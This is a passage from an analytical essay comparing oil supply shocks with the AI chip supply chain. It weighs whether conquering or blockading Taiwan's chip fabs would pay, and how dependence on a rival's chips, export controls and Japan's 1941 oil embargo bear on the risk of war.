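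Stockpiles can carry importers through a cut-off if exporters use the time to open other routes. Between March and October, exporters expanded the pipeline and shuttle routes, and in mid-October total Middle Eastern oil exports reached 24 million barrels a day, slightly more than before the war. But Bousso was right that importers could not have kept drawing down stocks indefinitely. The outcome might have been much worse if the new routes had taken another year.

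The recovery also relied on military force. The US Navy escorted tankers, and private contractors dealt with suspected mines that underwater drones had found. In *Defying war fears, Gulf oil producers keep massive crude flows moving*, Hilotin (2026) credits both the escorts and the rerouting of tankers. The crisis therefore doesn't show that markets could have coped without a navy. But Iran struck more than a dozen military bases in the Gulf, which gives some support to Gholz and Press's view that peacetime bases there do little to protect oil.

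China's behavior is the most useful evidence on the risk of war between importers. According to Collins, China faced a shortfall of 4 to 5 million barrels a day, partly because of an American blockade. It had a large navy, but it drew on its stocks and stayed out of the war.

### From crude oil to processed goods

Oil embargoes usually fail because a buyer refused by one producer can turn to another. Kelanic therefore considers a naval blockade the only real threat to a great power's oil. This reasoning doesn't apply to goods with few sellers. Hughes and Long found in *Is there an oil weapon?* that the power to coerce varied even between parts of the oil market, and they advised researchers to compare the structure of markets for different goods.

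Rare earths are a closer match for chips. These 17 metals go into strong magnets for cars, wind turbines and missiles. The ores are fairly common, but separating the metals and making the magnets requires specialised plants, most of them in China.

In September 2010 Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near islands that both countries claim, and Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months. China, which then mined more than 90 percent of the world's supply, denied imposing an embargo. It had already cut its export quotas for all countries that summer. Prices soared, then collapsed from the second half of 2011.

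Gholz studied the episode in *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (2014) and found the same kinds of adaptation as in oil. Investors were already backing mines in Australia and the United States. Chinese exporters smuggled metal out, or processed it just enough to escape the quotas. Manufacturers wasted less, redesigned their magnets or did without them. He concluded that China's market power had given it little lasting political leverage.

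But the fall in prices also hurt China's new competitors. Molycorp, which owned the American mine, went bankrupt in 2015. Its Australian rival, Lynas, survived with the help of loans backed by the Japanese government. China kept most of the processing, and the rest of the world remained dependent on it.

China used this position again in April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and magnets that contain them. Within two months, Ford had shut a Chicago factory for a week and Suzuki had stopped making one of its car models. In October China announced much wider controls, then suspended them for a year as part of a truce in which the United States also suspended some export restrictions. The April licence requirements stayed in force. In January 2026 China also banned exports to Japan's armed forces of goods with both civilian and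 military uses, including some rare earths.

Substitution did not work as well this time. The heavy rare earths on the April list are harder to get elsewhere than the light ones that Lynas and Molycorp mainly produced, and factories stopped before new suppliers could help. The Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which now owns the American mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price so that another collapse in prices would not ruin it. The company's large new magnet factory is not due to open until 2028. A bargain ended the immediate crisis in 2025, and it was possible because each side had something the other needed.

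### Could the chip market adapt?

The problems with rare earths are more severe for chips. If a blockade or an earthquake stopped production in Taiwan, buyers would have few finished AI chips in storage, because companies install them as fast as they can get them and a chip loses value as better ones appear.

The chip industry also has no producer with large spare capacity, as the oil industry has in Saudi Arabia. Fabs are so expensive that their owners try to run them constantly, and TSMC's most advanced lines were already full in 2026. Judging by market shares in the second quarter, Samsung's contract business would have to grow about thirteen-fold to replace all of TSMC's output. TSMC's fabs in Arizona and Japan would keep running, but most of its production is in Taiwan. Engineers would also have to redesign a chip before another company could make it, since each manufacturer's process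 is different.

The 2026 memory shortage shows how slowly supply responds even when prices rise sharply. The average price of working memory rose about 4.5-fold in the year to the third quarter, yet manufacturers shipped only 4 percent more, and most of their big new factories will not open until 2028. By contrast, after the invasion of Kuwait, oil producers replaced all of the lost world supply in four months.

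Rerouting chips helps when a government denies them to one country, but not when production has stopped everywhere. Chips are small and valuable, so they are much easier to smuggle than oil, and many already reach China that way. A Chinese company can also rent chips in a foreign data centre if the governments involved allow it.

The best way to adapt may be to get more out of existing chips. Older chips can do much of the same work if a company uses more of them and pays for the extra electricity. Owners can move compute from less valuable uses to more valuable ones, and because five American companies hold most of the world's compute, a few decisions could shift a great deal of it. Researchers can also make models more efficient, so the same number of chips could do more while production is halted.

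### Losing new chips and losing installed ones

Oil and chips differ most in the immediate effect of a cut-off. Oil can be burned only once, so an importer that loses its supply must use its stocks or consume less. Chips keep working for years, so if TSMC stopped production tomorrow, every AI model now in use could keep running.

Some simple arithmetic shows the difference. Stanford HAI put the world's compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. Assume that this growth would otherwise continue and that no chips wear out:

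| What happens | World compute after one year (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Growth continues | 56 |
| Production of new chips stops | 17 |
| A fifth of installed chips are lost, but production continues | 53 |
| Production stops and a fifth of installed chips are lost | 14 |

After a year without new chips, the world would have only 30 percent of the compute it had expected. This would ruin many companies' plans and probably their share prices, but nobody would have less compute than at the start. Losing a fifth of installed chips would disrupt services immediately, but fabs running at the expected rate could replace them in about two months if there were data centres to put them in.

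The most dangerous case would be a war that both stopped chip production in Taiwan and destroyed data centres, because the owners could not replace what they lost until production resumed elsewhere. Each surviving data centre would become more valuable, both to its owner and as a target.

### When adaptation removes the motive for force

A state can wait out a cut-off if its stocks last until replacements arrive. Stocks last as long as their size divided by the daily shortfall, so a state can gain time by storing more or needing less. China did both with oil. If Taiwanese chip production stopped for everyone, installed chips would serve a similar purpose. They would probably keep working long enough for at least some new fabs to be built elsewhere, and governments would have good reason to cooperate on building them. A state in this position might be desperate for more compute, but it would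 not be running out as Germany was running out of fuel in 1942.

A cut-off aimed at one country is harder to wait out, because other countries' compute keeps growing. Suppose China has 10 percent of the world's compute and doubles its compute in a year through its own production, smuggling and purchases of permitted chips. If the world total grows by a factor of 3.3 in that year, China's share still falls to about 6 percent.

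China can therefore adapt well enough to keep its economy and AI companies running and still fall further behind the United States. Stockpiles and efficient models reduce the need for chips, but they can't relieve the fear that a rival is pulling ahead, since the rival can run the same models on more chips. Despite adapting, Chinese leaders are most likely to still have a motive to use force if they expect AI to settle the balance of power before their own fabs catch up.

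## Would conquering chip factories pay?

A state that fears falling behind in AI has reason to attack only if the attack would bring it compute or slow its rival. The obstacles Emily Meierding listed suggest that capturing oilfields is seldom profitable. A chip factory differs from an oilfield because it depends on skilled people and the economy around it. In the 1990s, the American political scientists Peter Liberman and Stephen Brooks disagreed about whether a conqueror can still profit from an advanced economy.

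When Liberman (1993) wrote *The Spoils of Conquest*, most scholars thought that conquering an industrial country would not pay. They expected nationalist workers to strike, sabotage machines and work slowly, and the occupying army to cost more than the factories yielded. Liberman argued that ruthless invaders can avoid this by repressing opposition and forcing the defeated society to collaborate. Rich societies offer more to take, and he thought they were also easier to coerce, since people who don't grow their own food must work or starve, and modern transport and communications help an occupier punish resistance.

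His book *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) tests the argument on five occupations: Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, the Japanese empire, Nazi-occupied Western Europe, and Soviet-dominated Eastern Europe. Conquest paid poorly in Belgium and at first in the Ruhr, which he attributed to the occupiers' lack of ruthlessness.

Liberman counted only what an occupier gains from a territory minus what it spends to hold it. He left out the cost of the war, any sanctions, and the strategic benefit of weakening a neighbour. He accepted that conquest usually loses money once the war and other states' reactions are included. Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you*, a review that calls Liberman's book clever but unconvincing, emphasizes those reactions. Japan's expansion led to a clash with the much stronger United States, and Soviet control of Eastern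 Europe led to NATO and an expensive arms race.

### What Germany and the Soviet Union took

Nazi Germany is the best evidence for Liberman's view. Money from abroad covered about a quarter to a third of its war costs, according to Scherner and White's *Paying for Hitler's War*. France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output, and by 1943 half of the French workforce was working for the German war effort. Germany exploited the more developed countries more thoroughly than the poorer ones, as Liberman's theory predicts. Evasion did not greatly reduce what Germany received, although clandestine production in the Netherlands came to 20–25 percent of farm output. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, estimate that France's payments were large enough to require a 16 percent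 cut in consumption for twenty years.

Germany found factories harder to exploit than treasuries. In 1941 and 1942 it tried to get French and Dutch companies to supply its army. *The contribution of Occupied Europe to the German wartime economy* (2019), which draws on the historians Klemann and Kudryashov, reports that these attempts failed once local stocks of materials and spare parts ran out and subcontractors stopped delivering components. Germany found it easier to move machines and workers home. The attempts can't have failed completely, given how much French industry delivered overall, but they show that a captured factory struggles to produce once it loses its suppliers.

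Liberman estimated that Moscow took $19.9 billion from Eastern Europe between 1945 and 1960 and gave back $1.2 billion in aid. *Reparations from World War II* (2015), a blog post that reproduces his table, shows that East Germany supplied 85 percent of the total. Only $1.3 billion of East Germany's $16.8 billion was booty, and nearly all the rest came from current production, so the Soviets gained far more from factories they kept running than from goods they carried off. The size of the gain is uncertain because other figures in the same post put East Germany's payments at only a quarter to a third of Liberman's estimate.

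These gains did not last. Bunce (1985), in *The empire strikes back*, finds that the early transfers to Moscow roughly matched what the United States gave Western Europe under the Marshall Plan, but that by the early 1980s the bloc had become a serious burden in many respects. In 1988 a report to the Soviet premier put the subsidy to the East European allies at $17 billion a year. That is nearly as much as the net gain in the table, although inflation makes the two figures hard to compare. Liberman replied that the allies spent more on their armies than they received in subsidies, and that those armies served Soviet defence. This reply is weak because Moscow had sent troops into Hungary and Czechoslovakia and could not be sure that those countries' soldiers would fight for it.

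*The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (Brooks, 1999) makes this objection and a broader one about the choice of cases. The sample includes only countries conquered firmly enough for the occupier to start extracting wealth. Countries that fight hard tend not to meet that condition, and they would probably also be the hardest to exploit. France fell in six weeks, and its leaders then tried to win favour with Germany. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) reports that they handed over far more money and labour than the armistice required, partly because in 1941 they expected Britain to surrender. Nobody knows what Germany could have extracted from Britain. If Taiwan fell only after a long fight, China would be occupying a society more like Britain than like France.

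### Why advanced economies may yield less

Brooks accepts that ruthlessness can suppress resistance. His main argument is that conquering an advanced economy would now yield little even if nobody resisted, because of how companies produce things.

One reason is that many of the machines a conqueror could move home are of little use without the people who know how to run them. An overseer can see whether a labourer is digging, but can't easily tell whether an engineer is solving a problem or stalling. Closer supervision tends to reduce innovation, and investors avoid a place whose ruler can't credibly promise not to confiscate their money. These losses build up, so a conquered high-technology industry would fall further behind each year.

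Production is also spread across countries. In the past, an invader that captured a country's car industry got almost everything needed to build a car. Now it might get only a transmission factory, and would have to make the engine and body itself or buy them from companies that may refuse to sell. Technology is spread out too. In 1992 IBM, Siemens and Toshiba agreed to develop a memory chip together, so an army that conquered any one of their home countries might have captured only part of the technology.

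Liberman had answers to some of this. He pointed out that computers, cameras and microphones help a police state at least as much as they help dissidents. A fast and ruthless invader could also close the borders before many experts escaped, as Brooks concedes. A captured transmission factory is still worth something, because the conqueror can sell transmissions. Brooks expects foreign buyers to switch to other suppliers before long, but he allows that the conqueror could charge a high price if the part were important and few others made it. TSMC fits this exception much better than a transmission factory does.

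He also argued that rich states have less need to conquer because their companies can buy what they want abroad. By 1989 American firms owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations, one reason the United States had nothing to gain by invading. China can't do the same in Taiwan. In 2015 Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed Chinese chip company, tried to buy stakes in three Taiwanese packaging and testing firms, and Taiwan's government stopped all three deals. In his latest book, Brooks finds that globalized manufacturing sometimes promotes peace and sometimes undermines it, according to New Books Network's *Stephen G. Brooks, "The Political Economy of Security" (Princeton UP, 2026)*.

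### Could China run TSMC's fabs?

The argument about dispersed production fits TSMC's fabs very well. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) describes what the fabs need from abroad: chip designs made with American or British software, lithography machines from the Netherlands, and specialty chemicals from a handful of mostly Japanese suppliers. Britain, the Netherlands, and Japan are all American allies.

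In August 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that an invasion would leave the company's factories inoperable. That October Chen Ming-tong, the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told lawmakers that TSMC could not keep producing chips without key foreign components and equipment such as ASML's. He said that even if China captured "the golden hen", it would get no golden eggs (3DTested's *Taiwan Security Bureau* reports the remarks).

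Both men wanted to discourage an invasion, so they had reason to overstate the point. They are probably right about lasting production of the most advanced chips but may be wrong about the first weeks or months. The installed machines would still be there after their maker withdrew support, and a fab could use whatever chemicals and spare parts it had in stock. French and Dutch factories also kept going until their stocks ran out.

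An occupier would also need the engineers, because much of what they know about coordinating thousands of delicate steps is not written down. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, suggest that the most advanced lithography machines might not work properly for even a day without skilled staff. An occupier could force engineers to come to work, as Liberman would expect, but it would struggle to prove that they had spoiled a batch of chips deliberately. Collins and Erickson think that even slightly less careful work could devastate output. TSMC's staff might still cooperate, since they would need wages and some might prefer a working company to a ruined one.

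China would also need chip designs. TSMC must already have its customers' design files for the chips it is making, but Nvidia and Apple would presumably send no new ones to a fab under Chinese control. Losing their designs would reduce the fab's revenue more than China's supply of compute, because Huawei and other Chinese companies design their own AI chips. Those companies would have to adapt their designs to TSMC's process, with help from TSMC's engineers.

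### A worked example

The conqueror's gain can be written as a formula:

*gain* = *V* × *s* × *i* × *c* − *W* − *S*

Here *V* is the value of the fabs' output in peacetime, *s* the share of the plant that survives, *i* the share of foreign inputs that still arrive, and *c* the share of staff effort that the conqueror can obtain. *W* is the cost of the war and *S* the cost of sanctions.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Let *V* be 100 over the first five years, and let war and sanctions together cost 40. Suppose 70 percent of the plant survives and the conqueror gets half the normal effort from the staff. The fabs have six months of supplies and then receive nothing, so *i* is six months out of five years, or 0.1.

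| Assumption | *s* | *i* | *c* | Output captured | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −36.5 |
| The plant survives intact | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | −35 |
| All staff cooperate | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 7 | −33 |
| Suppliers return after two years | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 24.5 | −15.5 |
| Inputs never stop | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 35 | −5 |
| Inputs never stop and all staff cooperate | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 70 | +30 |

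Foreign inputs matter most because they start at the lowest level. Fully restoring them raises output tenfold, while full cooperation only doubles it. The formula may understate their importance, since the lack of one chemical could stop a whole production line even if everything else arrived.

The example also suggests why Liberman and Brooks reached such different conclusions. A ruthless occupier can raise *c*, and possibly *s* if it frightens off saboteurs. Pressure on workers produced a great deal in occupied France, where industry had enough inputs and kept delivering a third or more of its output, but it would produce almost nothing in a fab without supplies.

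The size of *i* depends mainly on governments in Washington, The Hague and Tokyo. Yadav and Reason expect these governments to impose sanctions after an invasion but doubt the sanctions would last, because they would damage everyone's economy. In the example, suppliers who return after two years multiply the conqueror's output by seven. Sanctions would probably ease at the same time, which would reduce *S* as well. China would have fabs it couldn't run alone, while the allies would have machines and chemicals but far fewer advanced fabs to use them in. Each side could try to wait for the other to give in.

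China could also raise *i* without anyone's permission by making its own tools, parts and chemicals. But the better it gets at this, the less it needs Taiwan's fabs, because it could equip new ones at home. Conquest would help China most if its suppliers could keep TSMC's existing machines running but could not yet build equivalents. Even then, China would mainly gain the engineers' experience, which is the hardest thing to take by force.

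### Control without an invasion

War damage and sanctions make conquest unprofitable in most rows of the table, so a state that could get control without a war would have a much better chance of profiting. Collins and Erickson imagine how China might try this in 2027. In their scenario, the Chinese military holds live-fire exercises around Taiwan for months and demands that ships and aircraft stop in China for inspection. Insurers warn shippers away, food and fuel run low, and TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese state investors then offer to buy 51 percent of the company, and Beijing promises to protect traffic to the island once the sale goes through.

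The fabs would be undamaged, and suppliers might continue to deliver. Collins and Erickson think American allies and powerful interests in the United States might refuse to cut off a Chinese-owned TSMC because their economies need its chips. China could encourage this by continuing to sell to them. If all the plant survived, 80 percent of inputs arrived and staff effort fell by half, the formula would give an output of 40. The costs could be far below those of an invasion.

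They call this scenario unlikely, and it has obvious weaknesses. Taiwan's government could give itself a "golden share" with a veto over any takeover, as Britain has done with Rolls-Royce. American investors hold 41 percent of the TSMC shares that trade in Taiwan, and American authorities could try to invalidate sales made under military pressure. Many Taiwanese executives are American citizens or have children who are, and might not want to work for Beijing. Months of live fire around an island could also escalate into war. Still, the scenario shows that a fab's fragility protects it less against a buyer who keeps its suppliers and customers than against an army.

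### Taking chips instead of fabs

Finished chips are closer to a lootable resource, one that a captor can carry off or use with little skill or outside help. They are small and work anywhere with a suitable server and enough power.

If world compute keeps growing at its recent rate, it will rise by about 39 million H100-equivalents in a year, or 0.75 million a week. If China has about 10 percent of the world total, it has roughly 1.7 million, which is only slightly more than two weeks of that growth. Seizing two weeks of output from warehouses could therefore add more to China's supply of compute than years of trying to run a captured fab.

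This is an upper limit, though, because not all of those chips come from Taiwan, and buyers ship finished ones out quickly. Many of the chips on the island at any moment would be half-made or waiting for memory from South Korea. China could also seize them only once, and it already gets many chips by smuggling. The chips therefore add little to the case for invading, but an army already in Taiwan for other reasons would have a strong incentive to take them.

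### Gaining by denial

A conqueror might benefit even if the fabs never made another chip. If China is far behind and the United States depends on Taiwan, stopping production hurts the United States more than China. Liberman excludes this kind of gain from his accounts because it is strategic. Brooks considers whether conquest increases a state's relative power, but he looks mainly at what the conqueror acquires and much less at what its rivals lose.

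Another simplified example uses the earlier estimates that the United States has 72 percent of the world's compute and China has 10 percent. Suppose that in a normal year American compute grows by a factor of 3.3 and China's doubles. Suppose also that if Taiwanese production stops, the United States adds nothing and China adds 0.5 million H100-equivalents from its own fabs.

| | United States (millions) | China (millions) | American lead |
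|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 12.3 | 1.7 | 7 times |
| After a normal year | 40.6 | 3.4 | 12 times |
| After a year without Taiwanese production | 12.3 | 2.2 | 5 to 6 times |

China ends up with less compute than it would have had in peace, but its relative position is much better. Damage, missing supplies and uncooperative engineers limit the value of a captured fab, but they all help an attacker that wants to deny chips to others. It would not have to land troops, since a blockade could stop chips from leaving and materials from arriving.

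This is the strongest economic argument for an attack on Taiwan, but the advantage would be temporary, because the United States would keep its installed chips, and fabs in Arizona, Japan and South Korea would expand. An attack would also hurt China's own exporters, because its large electronics industry uses Taiwanese chips. China might not be able to keep making its own chips either, since its fabs rely on some foreign equipment and Huawei relies on foreign memory. Only a leader who expected AI to settle the balance of power within a few years would think a temporary advantage worth a war with the United States.

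### Would a threat to disable the fabs deter China?

In 2021, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested in *Parameters*, a US Army journal, that Taiwan could threaten to destroy its own chip factories if China invaded. The threat is meant to reduce what Beijing would gain from an invasion, and so give it less reason to attack.

The threat can work only if the fabs would tip the decision. Suppose Beijing values control of Taiwan at 10 for political reasons and working fabs at 1. It will attack if it expects losses from the war below 11. If it fully believes the fabs will be gone, it will attack only when it expects losses below 10. The threat therefore changes the decision only when expected losses are between 10 and 11. Yadav and Reason reach a similar conclusion. They think the fabs are secondary to the Chinese Communist Party's political aims in Taiwan, so losing them would do little or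 nothing to stop an invasion.

A leader who wanted to deny chips to the United States would be even harder to deter this way. If he values denial at 2, he will attack if the war costs less than 12, whether he or Taiwan closes the fabs.

Beijing might also doubt the threat, because once an invasion was succeeding, destroying the fabs would no longer prevent it, and Taiwanese people would lose an industry they would need under any government. Yadav and Reason add that the destruction could damage morale and let Beijing claim that it had tried to save the industry while "separatists" wrecked it. If Washington recommended the plan, people in Taiwan might conclude that American troops were not coming. The United States would have less material reason to retake the island if the fabs were gone.

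Supporters can reply that the main purpose is to keep the fabs from strengthening China after Taiwan's defeat, which doesn't depend on deterrence. That argument is stronger, particularly if suppliers might return after a year or two. But accepting it means treating Taiwan's largest company as a danger to be removed, and Taiwan's government has shown little interest in the argument.

Chen argued that Taiwan had no need to destroy anything, because the fabs would stop without foreign help. This avoids relying on a threat that Taiwan might not carry out, but deterrence then depends on whether Beijing believes that American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers would stay away while companies in their own countries ran short of chips.

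## Does dependence on a rival's chips restrain war or provoke it?

Chen's claim that captured fabs would stop without foreign suppliers is part of an older argument that trade discourages war, because countries that depend on each other both lose a great deal by fighting. On this view, China's dependence on chips and machines from the United States and its allies gives it a reason for restraint. But Japan depended on American oil in 1941, and it attacked the United States about four months after losing that supply.

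### Two views of dependence

Liberal theorists of international relations hold that trade restrains states because war would end the trade. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* describes an estimate by Ling Feng and three co-authors that doubling the trade between two countries lowers their risk of militarized conflict by roughly 30 percent. A pair with a 2 percent risk each year would then face a risk of about 1.4 percent.

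The best-known version of this argument for compute is the silicon shield, the claim that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island because war would hurt all sides too much. Eyck Freymann, who writes about the defence of Taiwan, told UALR Public Radio (2026) that losing the island's chip factories could set the world economy back by years.

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power and insecurity, argue instead that dependence can provoke war. A state that buys something vital from a rival is vulnerable because the rival can stop selling. The buyer therefore has a reason to seize the source, or to take enough territory to do without the rival.

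There is historical evidence for both views. Britain and Germany traded heavily in 1913 and went to war the next year, but a world war also followed the collapse of world trade in the early 1930s. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, a review essay, finds considerable evidence on each side, so the amount of trade alone can't tell us whether dependence restrains war or provokes it.

### What leaders expect

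In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that both theories leave out "a state's expectations of the future trade and investment environment" (quoted in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on the book). In his account, dependence restrains leaders who expect trade to last but provokes those who expect to lose it, because they foresee decline and may prefer to fight before it sets in.

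A little algebra shows how this works. Suppose a state gains *B* if trade continues and loses *C* if its partner cuts it off, because its factories and army have come to rely on the imports. If *p* is the probability that trade continues, then:

*expected value of peace* = *p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*

In this invented example, *B* is 10 and *C* is 20 for a heavily dependent state, and *B* is 2 and *C* is 4 for a lightly dependent one. War is worth −8 to either state.

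| Probability that trade continues | Value of peace, heavily dependent state | Value of peace, lightly dependent state |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1.4 |
| 50% | −5 | −1 |
| 20% | −14 | −2.8 |

When the probability *p* that supply continues is 90 percent, the heavily dependent state has more to lose from war than the lightly dependent one. At 20 percent it prefers war, as it does whenever *p* is below 40 percent. The lightly dependent state never prefers war, because it would lose only 4 even if supply were certain to be cut off.

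The theory's main weakness is that expectations are hard to measure. Most governments have some officials who predict disaster, so a historian who knows that war broke out can usually find a pessimistic memo from the year before. A fair test also needs cases in which leaders expected to lose vital trade and kept the peace. Still, the theory clearly predicts that China's level of dependence on a rival's chips affects the risk of war less than whether Beijing expects its access to last.

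### Japan loses its oil

Japan in 1941 is the classic case of dependence leading to war. It imported over 90 percent of its oil, according to the naval affairs site CIMSEC, and about 80 percent of those imports came from the United States, according to Defense Media Network's *The "Noose Around Japan's Neck"*. Japan had been fighting a large war in China since 1937, and the United States opposed that war.

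The United States tightened its trade restrictions on Japan step by step. In January 1940 it ended the two countries' 1911 commercial treaty, which left it free to limit exports. That summer it restricted aviation fuel. In September, Japanese troops entered northern Indochina, a French colony, and Japan signed the Tripartite Pact with Germany and Italy. The United States responded by stopping sales of scrap iron and steel to Japan. It kept selling Japan ordinary oil because President Franklin Roosevelt made Germany his priority and wanted to avoid a war in the Pacific while his forces were still weak.

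Japan turned to the obvious alternative supplier, the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia), which produced more oil than Japan used. Negotiations there failed on 17 June 1941. On 2 July, Japan's leaders met in the presence of Emperor Hirohito and concluded that the war in China must continue and would require the Indies' oil, even at the risk of fighting the United States and Britain. Takshashila Institution's *US-Dutch oil embargo and Pearl Harbor* (2025) takes this account from the historian David Van Reybrouck.

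Later that month Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, within reach of Malaya and the Indies. The United States froze Japanese assets on 25 July and then stopped all oil exports to Japan, according to JACAR, an official Japanese archive. Roosevelt may not have intended a complete embargo, but Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, applied the freeze so strictly that Japan could buy no oil. Roosevelt let this stand, apparently because he feared being called an appeaser, according to The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy*. The Dutch government in exile joined the embargo.

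Japan could now estimate how long its oil would last. CIMSEC puts Japan's stockpile at about 54 million barrels, of which 29 million belonged to the navy. The country used over 32 million barrels a year and produced about 3 million, so the stockpile would last about 22 months. If a Pacific war doubled consumption, it would last less than 11. Each month that Japan negotiated, it used up oil that its fleet would need if the talks failed.

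In September the war minister told students to economize because of the embargo. The navy warned that by late 1942 or early 1943 it could not support Japan's forces anywhere in the Pacific, according to the blog post *From Dialogue to War*. On 5 November a second imperial conference agreed to go to war in early December unless diplomacy succeeded. On 26 November Secretary of State Cordell Hull presented terms that included withdrawal from China and Indochina. Japan's leaders regarded them as an ultimatum.

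On 7 December Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to keep it from interfering while Japan seized Southeast Asia. They did not bomb the fuel tanks there, although burning them would have immobilised every ship in the Pacific Fleet. Penn State's *The Prize, Chapter 16 Overview* quotes the oil historian Daniel Yergin, who considers oil central to the decision for war but writes that the Japanese "forgot about oil when it came to planning Operation Hawaii". Japan captured the Indies' oilfields within months, but American submarines later sank so many tankers that little of the oil reached Japan.

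### Did the embargo cause the war?

Japan's imperial aims came before the embargo, and many historians give them more weight as a cause of the war. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and the rest of China in 1937, while American oil was still available. It wanted the Indies' oil largely to continue the war in China, and its leaders accepted the risk of fighting the United States at a conference three weeks before the freeze. Japan could also have tried to get its oil back by leaving China, but its leaders refused.

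The United States opposed Japan for reasons beyond China. In a study of Roosevelt's decisions, Ryohei Nakagawa identifies two points of no return. The first, a psychological one, was the Tripartite Pact in September 1940, because it connected Japan to the war in Europe. The second was Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941, which improved the odds of beating Germany and so let Roosevelt act more boldly. On this account, the embargo was one step in a confrontation that was already hard to stop.

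These facts weaken the claim that dependence caused the war, but the embargo still explains a good deal. In July 1941 Japan accepted the risk of war with the United States, and by November it had chosen a date. The best explanation for the hurry is Japan's shrinking oil stockpile, along with its fear that the American fleet would soon be far larger. If the United States had kept selling it oil, Japan might well have kept fighting in China without attacking Hawaii.

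Copeland's theory can also explain the failure of the Dutch talks. By June, before the freeze, Japan had learned that its main alternative supplier would not commit to selling it enough, so its expectations of future trade were falling. A supporter of the theory could also argue that the tariffs of the early 1930s persuaded Japanese leaders that they needed an empire to be sure of markets and raw materials. The tariffs can be only part of the explanation, since other countries lost export markets in the Depression and did not invade their neighbours.

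Under Meierding's definitions, Japan's drive south was an oil campaign, because Japan was already at war. It is also the strongest evidence that a supplier can turn a hostile buyer into an attacker by cutting off its supply. Japan was hostile before the embargo, but the embargo gave it a deadline and left it to choose between giving up the war in China and starting a larger one.

### The network behind TSMC

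Phuong Pham and Melle Scholten argue in *The Chain of Peace* (2026) that dependence on chips should restrain China more than dependence on oil restrained Japan. They accept Copeland's point that simple trade is a weak deterrent. A country can seize oil, grain or ore instead of buying it, and in 1941 Japan could expect captured oilfields to produce oil. An invader couldn't secure advanced chips this way, because the inputs come from many countries and it would capture only one of them.

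Pham and Scholten think the idea of a "silicon shield" is misleading because the network of suppliers behind TSMC is what protects Taiwan. If TSMC could make chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, they argue, its fabs would be a reason to invade. The network includes TSMC's foreign suppliers and the companies that supply them, such as Trumpf and Zeiss in Germany, which make lasers and optics for ASML's lithography machines. Pham and Scholten compare it to the *testudo*, a Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together. ASML and TSMC can also reportedly disable the lithography machines remotely.

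*Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), a study by Pham and Scholten, examines all international crises and whether they escalated. It compares ordinary trade with trade in global value chains, in which companies in several countries each contribute part of a product. Pham and Scholten conclude that value chains promote peace on the whole, and that bringing production home can make war more likely.

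Their method, qualitative comparative analysis, does not produce an effect size like the 30 percent for trade in general. Researchers record which conditions were present in each case, then look for combinations that regularly occur with an outcome. Suppose 18 of 20 crises between states with strong value-chain ties ended without escalation. That would be little evidence that the ties prevent escalation if 85 percent of all crises ended the same way. Countries with such ties also tend to be rich, and many are allies, which could explain the peace equally well.

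Value-chain trade is also a much broader category than trade in goods that only one supplier makes, so the claim about chokepoints rests heavily on the paper's case study of chips in relations between Taiwan, China and the United States. That is only one case, and peace has lasted there for many other reasons too.

The difficulty of running captured fabs would not stop a Chinese leader who wanted the island itself. The network could deter him only through the threat that suppliers would stop selling to China after an attack. The less China still has to lose, the weaker that threat is. If, for illustration, full access to foreign chips and machines were worth 100 to China and wartime access were worth 20, China would lose 80 by attacking. If peacetime controls had already cut the value of its access to 40, it would lose only another 20.

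Pham and Scholten therefore think the United States is weakening its own deterrent. Export controls push China to replace foreign suppliers, and China would risk less by attacking Taiwan if it no longer needed them. Subsidies for American fabs could also make Washington less willing to defend Taiwan. A break between the United States and Europe would be another danger, because the Netherlands and Germany control some of the most important links in the supply chain. They recommend narrow export controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for removal. They don't object to a TSMC factory in Arizona but oppose any attempt to reproduce the whole supply chain in the United States.

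Copeland's theory suggests a less gloomy view of Chinese self-sufficiency, because whether it makes war more likely depends on what Beijing expects from Washington. In the earlier table, becoming less dependent removes some of the restraint on a state that trusts its supplier, but it removes the motive for war if the state expects to be cut off.

### What Washington has taught Beijing to expect

The American export controls of October 2022 were a policy of denial from the start. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes one aim as to "choke off China's access to the future of AI". The Biden administration extended the controls in October 2023. In December 2024 it restricted exports to 140 more companies and other organisations, and offered exemptions to countries, such as Japan and the Netherlands, that adopted matching controls.

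The policy has moved in both directions under President Trump, and Pham and Scholten list the reversals. In July 2025 the administration lifted restrictions on chip design software. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, case by case, and later cleared sales to around ten Chinese companies. It has also taken a share of the revenue in exchange for access. A memo in May 2026 reaffirmed the ban on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

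Chinese companies could still rent Blackwells abroad. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese laboratory Moonshot of using servers in Thailand that contained banned chips, "likely to train its AI models". A bill to restrict this kind of remote access passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but stalled in the Senate, and a revised version has since passed the House (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

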